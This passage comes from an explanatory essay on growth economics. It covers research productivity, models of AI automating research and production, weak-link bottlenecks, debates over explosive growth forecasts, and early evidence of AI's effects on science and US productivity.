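| Ideas add less to growth than they did | Patents and technical measures speed up much more than TFP |
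| Research spreads over more products | The number of products rises as fast as research, and each improves no faster |

The population explanation uses the same equation as the first row. If it is correct, growth should keep rising in an economy where output again pays for ever more researchers, unless ideas are close to running out. Observing such a rise would be evidence for the explanation.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists three historical observations that semi-endogenous growth theory predicts: the long acceleration of growth, its end as population growth slowed, and a highest long-term rate of economic growth close to the highest rate at which populations grow, around 3 per cent a year. These observations provide indirect tests of other explanations for falling research productivity. Depletion alone does not predict the acceleration, and mismeasurement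 does not predict its end. The third observation is a loose test because research effort can grow faster than population for decades.

How steeply research productivity falls is more useful to know than the fact that it falls. In semi-endogenous growth theory, the steepness helps determine whether growth would accelerate if machines filled the role of the extra people that rising output once supported. The answer also depends on which work the machines do.

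### Machines that do research while people make the goods

Suppose machines do all research from now on, while a fixed number of people still do all other work. With capital's share of output at one third, output is:

output = A × capital^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

If people save a constant share of their income, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Capital is then proportional to A^(3/2), so doubling technology eventually brings 2.8 times as much capital. If a constant share of that capital does research, research effort also rises 2.8-fold. With λ equal to one, the idea production function becomes:

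growth rate of A ∝ A^(3/2 − β)

Growth accelerates if β is below 1.5, or equivalently if r is above 0.67. The economy-wide r is only 0.32, which corresponds to a β of 3.1. At that value, each doubling of technology brings 2.8 times as many automated researchers, but each one adds only about a ninth as much to growth, so the growth rate falls to a third of its previous level. With a fixed number of researchers, it would fall to a ninth. Automating research would therefore bring a burst of growth that still fades, but more slowly than it would without automation.

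Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of economic models of advanced AI. Machines that could do all production work would raise growth dramatically in nearly every model they examined. Machines that could do research would speed up this rise in growth, but might not cause it on their own.

The result is sensitive to the correction for researchers' ability. The corrected r of 0.42 from the data of Bloom and colleagues is still too low, but Ekerdt and Wu's own figures imply an r between about 0.8 and 1.1, at which growth would accelerate even if people still made all the goods. Economists do not know how steep the decline is well enough to settle the question.

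### A century of progress in a decade

Technology can also advance very fast for a while without a self-sustaining loop, if research effort grows fast enough for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. It sets λ at 0.75, which lowers β to 2.4 and leaves r almost unchanged, at 0.31.

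MacAskill and Moorhouse take 4 per cent annual growth in research effort as normal, which produces TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year. Technology has to advance ten times as fast, which immediately requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Ideas then also become harder to find at ten times the usual rate, so research effort has to keep growing by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. They estimate that research effort would have to increase about 620-fold in total over the decade.

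They think AI could supply far more than that. The computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. In a more conservative scenario, AI research effort matches all human research and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, a rise of about ten million-fold. They calculate that this would yield more than 300 years' worth of progress.

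Solving the paper's equation with continuous growth gives somewhat less favourable numbers. Research effort would have to increase about 2,700-fold to produce a century of progress, and the scenario's ten million-fold increase would produce about 280 years of progress. That increase is still thousands of times larger than the one needed for a century, so steeply diminishing returns do not by themselves refute the argument for another acceleration.

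A more serious objection is that λ might not stay at 0.75 when research effort grows so much, because many experiments must be done in sequence and drug trials must wait for the disease to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this with a formula, suggested by Trammell, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much research then raises TFP growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold increase. But the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear when this is included. They expect AI researchers to avoid some of the delay by using simulations, better-designed experiments and existing data.

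The growth in this scenario comes from rapid increases in computing power and efficiency, not from the extra output that research creates. With r at 0.31, technological progress would slow again once those increases ended.

### A technology that does its own research

Some technologies could increase research effort directly, without waiting for the economy to grow. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Research effort is computing power times efficiency, and with computing power fixed it is simply proportional to efficiency, A. Then:

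growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth in efficiency accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above one. This threshold is higher than the 0.67 for the whole economy because the budget here cannot grow. But r can be much higher for a single technology than for the whole economy.

For computer chips it is 5, since β is 0.2. Suppose that chips designed their successors, that a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much research, and that the number of chips stayed the same. Each doubling of density would then raise the growth rate by 74 per cent. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take about 14 months, and density would become infinite in under five years. Real chips would not do this, because each generation needs a new factory and transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, but the 18-fold fall in research productivity would not be what prevented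 it.

For corn seed, r is about 0.14. Plant breeding would fail the test even if maize could do research.

### How high r is for software and AI

This test applies most plausibly to software, because AI companies can start using a better program almost at once. The most cited estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above one, but the 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one area clearly passes the test.

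Chan and colleagues calculate what these values would mean if machines did all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from the recent pace of one doubling every four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

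However, a λ of 1.40 is strange, because duplicated work should keep λ below one. If λ were one and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The date therefore depends less on λ than on whether r is above one.

Other measurements put r closer to the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures how quickly the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls, which bears more directly on how many AI researchers a company can run. It combines several estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year, meaning efficiency rises about 2.5-fold annually. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.85 to 0.88. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r between 1.05 and 1.08.

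Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both staff and computing power for experiments as research inputs. They assume that research inputs and the efficiency of AI training both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly one. Dividing the 2.5-fold growth in running efficiency by the growth in this broader measure would give about 0.84. So whether AI research passes can depend on whether one counts only researchers or also the computers they use.

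Cunningham and colleagues' model adds another step, because more efficient training helps research only if it leads to models that are better researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. With r at one, a one-point gain on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15 per cent for progress to accelerate on its own. They estimate from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that the actual increase has been around 9 per cent per point since the arrival of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code by themselves. The feedback loop was therefore about 60 per cent as strong as required, though they think it is getting stronger.

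This conclusion could easily be wrong, because estimates of yearly progress in AI training range from 1.5-fold for small models to ten-fold when they include every kind of software improvement. With ten-fold progress and the same growth in research inputs, r would be 2.1 and a gain of only 7 per cent per point would be enough, so the loop would already sustain itself. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how much computing power they have used to train recent models.

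Past data may also make r look too high. Efficiency rose while companies were rapidly buying computing power, and some methods work well only on very large computers. As Chan and colleagues point out, an estimate of r from those years credits researchers with progress that partly came from the hardware, and r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates may be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although one exceptional researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

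Even an r well above one would not by itself make progress infinite. Ord shows that infinite progress by a finite date requires each round of improvement to take less and less time, with no lower limit. If each round took three months and the gain doubled each time, capability would rise 2-fold, then 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, or about 1,000-fold in a year. Growth would accelerate enormously, but capability would still be finite at every date. Ord also describes equations in which growth stays faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity, such as one in which A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A).

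### Machines that do research and make the goods

Acceleration is much easier if machines can do all work, including building more machines. Labour no longer limits production, so doubling the machines doubles output:

output = A × capital

Suppose people reinvest a constant share of output, s, and machines never wear out. The growth rate of capital is then s × A, which rises whenever technology improves. Technology keeps improving because a growing stock of machines supplies ever more research effort. Growth therefore accelerates for any finite β, though more slowly when β is higher.

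To find out how slowly, let a constant share of the machines do research. The yearly additions to technology and capital are:

addition to A ∝ capital^λ × A^(1−β)

addition to capital = s × A × capital

Dividing the first by the second shows how much technology rises for each extra unit of capital. Adding up those increases gives, in the long run:

A ∝ capital^(λ/(1+β))

Technology therefore grows at λ/(1+β) times the growth rate of capital. At a β of 3.1 and a λ of one, that is a little under a quarter. The growth rate of capital is proportional to A, so it also rises by about a quarter of one per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in capital. If capital starts by growing at a rate g, its growth rate after t years is:

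g ÷ (1 − λgt/(1+β))

The denominator reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after (1+β)/(λg) years. With β at 3.1, λ at 1 and g at 5 per cent, that is 4.1/0.05, or 82 years. The working paper's β of 3.4 would give 88 years.

| Starting growth of capital | β | Starting growth of output | Years until output grows by 30 per cent a year | Years until the model blows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 6.2% | 65 | 82 |
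| 5% | 0.2 | 9.2% | 17 | 24 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 24.9% | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 36.7% | 0 | 6 |

The starting growth rate matters about as much as β. Suppose machines produce goods worth a third of their own value each year. Capital then grows by 5 per cent a year if people reinvest 15 per cent of output, and by 20 per cent if they reinvest 60 per cent. With the β measured for the whole American economy, an economy that starts at 5 per cent takes most of a lifetime to reach explosive growth, while one that starts at 20 per cent takes less than four years.

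The dates assume that technology is already growing at its long-run pace relative to capital when the machines take over. For the first row, this means TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year, which is close to the recent American figure. Starting from 1.4 per cent would bring the date forward by only two years. For the second row, it means 4.2 per cent, and starting from 1.4 per cent would delay the blow-up from 24 years to about 38.

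The calculations count each machine in a laboratory as one researcher, however advanced technology becomes. If better technology also made each machine a proportionally better researcher, 1+β would become β and every date would be earlier. The blow-up would come after 62 years instead of 82 in the first row, and after 4 instead of 24 in the second.

The calculations also assume that machines can do every job as well as people can, that saving stays constant, and that land, energy, minerals and other inputs don't run short. Tasks that machines cannot do would slow growth, perhaps by a lot.

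### Land and other inputs that nobody can build

The land and minerals can go into the same equation. Suppose output is proportional to A × capital^a, where a is below one because some inputs are fixed. Capital then becomes proportional to A^(1/(1−a)), and growth accelerates if:

r + a > 1

If a is one third, r must exceed 0.67, as in the earlier condition, but if a is one, any positive r is enough. Land was the fixed input in the historical loop between output and population, so r had to exceed land's share. Erdil and Besiroglu use this condition with an r of 0.32, which means growth accelerates as long as a is above 0.68 and fixed inputs take less than 32 per cent of output.

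To meet the condition, capital's share would have to rise from a third to just over two thirds, so machines would need to replace slightly more than half of what labour now contributes. This rough estimate holds only if the remaining human work keeps a constant share of output and does not become a bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how fast machines that build machines could multiply without any new ideas. The rate would be constant instead of rising, and whether it exceeded 30 per cent a year would depend on the cost of a machine that does one person's work. In their model, growth is explosive if:

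cost per AI worker ≤ 150,000 dollars × (share of output reinvested)^(10/7)

The computing needed to match a human brain has been estimated to cost about 15,000 dollars, by multiplying the 2023 price of computing by a rough estimate of how much computing a brain does. At that cost, a country has to reinvest only a fifth of its output, which rich countries have often done. But the 15,000 dollars covers chips and electricity, not the robot bodies that physical work would require, and nobody knows whether AI can do a person's work with the computing power of one brain.

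Still, by this calculation, growth could jump to a much higher rate even on the most pessimistic reading of the decline, that researchers have nearly exhausted the stock of ideas. Growth could not keep accelerating in that case, but it could stay at the higher rate until land, energy or some other input ran short.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examined nine objections and took regulation and inputs that cannot expand quickly most seriously. They also warn against confidence in their estimate, because it relies on applying growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

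### Loops that reinforce each other

In practice, machines would take over some work in many industries at once, and progress in one would help research in others. Higher output can also pay for more research in all of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for any number of technologies connected in these ways. Growth accelerates if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

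The mathematical form that Cunningham and colleagues describe starts from a grid of numbers. Each number is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in one stock, such as technology or capital, changes the yearly addition to another. For one particular mix of percentage increases in the stocks, every yearly addition rises by the same multiple of its own stock's increase. If that multiple, called the dominant eigenvalue, is above one, the additions grow faster than the stocks and growth accelerates.

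For an economy in which machines do all work, with β at 3.1 and λ at one, the grid is:

| | 1% more technology | 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to technology | −2.1% | +1% |
| Yearly addition to capital | +1% | +1% |

If technology rises by 1 per cent and capital by 3.4 per cent, the addition to technology rises by about 1.3 per cent and the addition to capital by about 4.4 per cent. Each addition rises by 1.29 times the percentage rise in its stock, so growth accelerates. If people still make the goods, a 1 per cent rise in capital raises the addition to capital by a third of one per cent instead of 1 per cent. The multiple then falls to 0.69, and growth slows.

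Two technologies can also sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software times the efficiency of chips, and that these researchers work on both. If r is 0.6 in each field, progress in either would slow if the other stopped improving. But an improvement in either field also provides more researchers for the other. With equal λ in both fields, growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than one, and here they add up to 1.2. An estimate of r below one for software would therefore not rule out an acceleration if AI also did chip research.

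In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulated growth rate becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that machines cannot yet do don't prevent this in their model if automation spreads to them fast enough. The six-year figure deserves much less weight than this general condition about the speed of automation, because it depends on trends from a period of unusually rapid AI progress and on returns to software research that are very uncertain.

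Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These are judgments rather than measurements, but their order fits the equations. Producing more chips, which has the highest probability, depends least on new ideas because an economy with enough robots can build more chip factories to a design it already has.

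## Whether faster research would bring faster growth, and what AI has changed so far

Most calculations about machines and accelerating growth assume that machines can do all research, or all work. Today's AI does some tasks extremely well and others badly or not at all, so whether faster research brings faster growth depends on how much the tasks that still need people hold back the rest.

### Why slow tasks hold back fast ones

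A hospital needs people to diagnose patients, operate on them, wash them and keep the accounts. If accounting became free, the hospital would save some money, but it could not treat many more patients. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and build a growth model around them.

How much weak links reduce output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is one or more, an unlimited amount of a single task makes output unlimited, but if σ is below one, every task is essential.

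Take an economy with two groups of tasks, X and Z, that each account for half of all costs. When σ is 0.5, output is:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

If X and Z both start at 100, output is 100. If machines raise X to 1,000, output rises to 182, and if they raise it to 10,000, output rises to 198. Even if X, which covers half of all tasks, became free and unlimited, output would only double, to 200.

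More generally, when tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, making half of all tasks free raises output by about 35 per cent. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, and making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Even if AI did half of all paid work for free and in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth.

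These figures assume that the amount of other work stays the same. The gain is larger if people who lose their jobs move into the remaining tasks. The table compares the two cases for an economy in which people do all the work until machines take over half of it.

| σ | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2-fold |
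| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.75 | 8-fold | 16-fold |

The gain depends heavily on σ, which economists have measured only indirectly. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, but argue that σ must be lower, because the measured figure also reflects firms handing tasks over from people to machines. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, choose a σ of 0.5 and note that other estimates lie on both sides of one.

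Weak links also change how we interpret past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. Nobody had recorded which tasks machines did each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

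They also simulate machines gradually taking over tasks in both research and production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. This faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 per cent. The United States has not sustained that rate since, so the simulation's dates are probably too early even if its other assumptions are right.

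If machines can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Many people who build AI expect much faster growth, and soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Most economists expect far less. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar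 Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in detail against the high forecasts. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline.

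They advise people to think about the level of income before the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. Amodei's range implies an economy four to eight times as large in 15 years. Thinking about income levels is a good check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI, because people's sense of a plausible income comes from a century of 2 per cent growth.

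They mainly argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly and in every part of the economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, even as it gets cheap. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of what the economy gains. AI also has to speed up technological progress by automating research.

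If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. But they are not independent, since an AI that could quickly take over work throughout the economy could probably do research as well. The research condition may also be stronger than necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that machines that build more machines could bring explosive growth without any new ideas. The spending condition is harder to dismiss, because it has failed for computers, whose share of income has fallen.

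A model by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's own institute, produces growth as fast as Amodei describes only in the most extreme of its three scenarios. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output grows by 15 per cent a year. In the most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

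Faster research adds very little in any of the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Research effort is also 32 per cent higher, because the model gives research the same share of output with or without AI. With returns to research (r) of about 0.35, this would eventually raise the level of technology by 10 per cent. But the full gain takes decades, and by 2030 technology is only 0.6 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues say this result is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out AI research that leads to better AI.

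Moll has also put money on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho will pay 240,000 dollars if American output per person rises by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, William MacAskill and two others will pay 60,000 dollars. The increase must be above the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does not count. At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent, so both sides could think it unlikely and still want to bet.

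### Delays and permanent limits

Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy in 2080 or 2100, so they disagree with Amodei only about timing. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu also argued about whether some bottlenecks might last forever. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the probability of such growth at 65 per cent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent, both assuming that someone builds AI that can do most or all human tasks.

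Clancy explained the steady growth of the last century with a simple model. Machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year, and the displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those has about 1 per cent more people working on it. If research also gets 1 per cent harder each year, the two changes cancel out and growth stays at 2 per cent. In this model, automation has made up for research getting harder for a century, and growth can explode only if machines take over tasks much faster than before or take over all of them.

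Besiroglu expects both. Engineers used to automate one narrow task at a time, often by redesigning a whole factory around a new machine. A sufficiently capable AI could learn many tasks at once, and investors can pay for more computing power whenever it is profitable. He argued that output could rise 10-fold to 100-fold even if a quarter of all tasks remained impossible for AI.

The formula for weak links supports the lower end of his range. If machines do three quarters of all tasks for free and the displaced workers move to the rest, output rises 16-fold when σ is 0.5 and about 7-fold when it is 0.3. Whether growth is explosive then depends on how fast automation happens. A 16-fold rise over 20 years means growth of about 15 per cent a year, while the same rise over a century means less than 3 per cent. Very fast growth could therefore last for decades even if there were a permanent limit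 on what machines can do, but it might not happen at all if automation were slow, with or without such a limit.

Many of the bottlenecks that Clancy listed would cause delays. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has written down how to do them. Builders need planning permission and doctors need licences. Besiroglu replied that companies could test hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that the enormous profits available would push governments to relax their rules. Clancy found many of these replies speculative. He accepted that no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they probably would.

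Other items on his list could be permanent. People may always prefer human musicians and teachers, or insist on human judges. Rival advertisers and political parties may use AI mostly to cancel out each other's efforts. As everything else gets cheaper, these activities could take up a growing share of spending, and average growth would slow even while some industries improved very quickly.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates growth with three obstacles: AI developers invest too little because others capture part of the benefit, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers never move between tasks. Even with all three together, growth in the simulation becomes explosive around the point where machines can do all economically valuable work. The simulation gives little evidence about whether machines will ever reach that point.

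The evidence for delay is much better than the evidence for a permanent limit. Delays in trials, construction and regulation are easy to observe, but nobody knows which tasks, if any, will always need people. This supports Moll and Imas's view of the next 10 to 15 years, but it is a poor basis for claiming that growth can never accelerate again.

Years of argument have hardly brought the two camps closer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by the sceptic in the 2023 debate, describes a 2022 tournament between 89 forecasters with strong records and 80 AI experts. The median forecaster gave a 5 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 per cent. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts'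 did not change. In a later exercise, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the opposing case and still did not agree. The sceptic argues that people reasonably keep the views they started with because the arguments on both sides are weak.

### Matrix multiplication and depletion

Data on how AI has affected research should eventually be more persuasive than arguments about the future. Matrix multiplication is a clear example from mathematics, because researchers had tracked progress on the problem for more than half a century.

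A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices in tasks such as weather forecasting and AI. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices repeatedly into four blocks and using his method at every level lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered it to 2.376. Over the next 34 years, a series of long and difficult papers lowered it only to 2.371.

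This looked very much like depletion. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2015) that the usual way of refining the 1990 method could not reach an exponent of 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could not reach 2.3078.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The drop from 2.371 to 2.25 is almost 30 times as large as the total drop between 1990 and 2024.

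The slow progress after 1990 therefore reflected the limits of one family of methods and was a very poor guide to how much improvement was left. This supports Southwood's argument that researchers can escape depletion by changing their approach. But the same work also left no room for further improvement. Many researchers had expected the exponent to reach 2, but it cannot go below 2.25.

A breakthrough raises research productivity only if it takes less effort than such a result used to, and effort is hard to measure when machines do the work. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If each agent counts as a person, that is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. But research effort is research spending divided by researchers' pay.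 If an agent cost a dollar an hour, the work would cost 880,000 dollars and count as about nine researchers working for a year at 100,000 dollars each. AI could therefore seem to have raised research productivity enormously or hardly at all, depending on how effort is counted.

We also can't tell from a lower exponent how much an idea is worth. For matrices a million numbers wide, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would by itself cut the work to about a fifth. But the exponent ignores constant factors, which were so large in earlier record-breaking methods that nobody used those methods in practice.

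Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and quickly discard the failures. A drug company has to wait years for trial results, and a plant breeder has to wait for the harvest. The mathematical results are strong evidence that people had missed large discoveries, but much weaker evidence that research will speed up in fields where testing takes most of the time.

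### More papers and better ideas

Across science as a whole, the clearest effect of AI so far is that its users publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, used the wording of preprints to detect help from AI. Authors who seemed to use it posted about a third more papers on the main site for physics and computer science, and over 50 per cent more on sites for biology and social science.

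The same study gives a reason to doubt that knowledge grew as fast. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Polished writing used to be a sign of careful work, and AI has made it easy to produce. If a scientist writes a third more papers but each contains a quarter less that is new, she adds no more to knowledge than before.

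A larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) by Hao, Xu and colleagues, also covers older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. It analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of this gap may have nothing to do with AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists are probably quicker to adopt new tools. Research that used AI also covered a range of topics that was almost 5 per cent narrower. An October 2026 study of 7.2 million papers found that research in computer science had narrowed too.

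Narrower research could make depletion worse. In Kortum's model, it means drawing more often from the same lottery, where each new record is harder to beat, and leaving other lotteries untried. But if growth has stalled because research is spread over too many products, some concentration would help. Determining which effect is larger requires knowing whether crowded topics produce more valuable discoveries, which a count of topics doesn't show. Citations are a poor guide too, because a crowded topic has more authors to cite each paper.

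### American productivity in late 2026

Even valuable ideas raise growth only when firms use them, and so far AI has had little visible effect on productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the boom's effect on output. Data-centre construction, one of the largest investment expansions in the country's peacetime history, has raised output by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total effect to about 0.6 per cent.

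Those gains come from extra spending, so they would largely disappear if the boom ended. They don't show whether the economy can produce more from the same labour and capital. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* on 27 November that "we're still waiting for AI's productivity boom".

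Any effect of AI on growth through research would be hard to see this early. If AI had permanently raised research effort by a quarter at the start of 2025, and λ equals one, TFP growth would have risen from 1.4 to 1.75 per cent a year, and by the end of 2026 TFP would be about 0.7 per cent higher than otherwise. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, for reasons unrelated to technology. A rise in productivity would not prove that research had improved either, because AI can also help people do existing office work faster.

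For now, AI has probably made measured research productivity fall further, because companies are spending far more on AI research, including the computers it needs, while TFP growth has hardly changed. If the research raises TFP growth later, the calculation will have included the spending years before the benefit. Almost all the differences between the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues appear after 2027, so the figures for 2026 are compatible with both the modest scenario and the extreme one.
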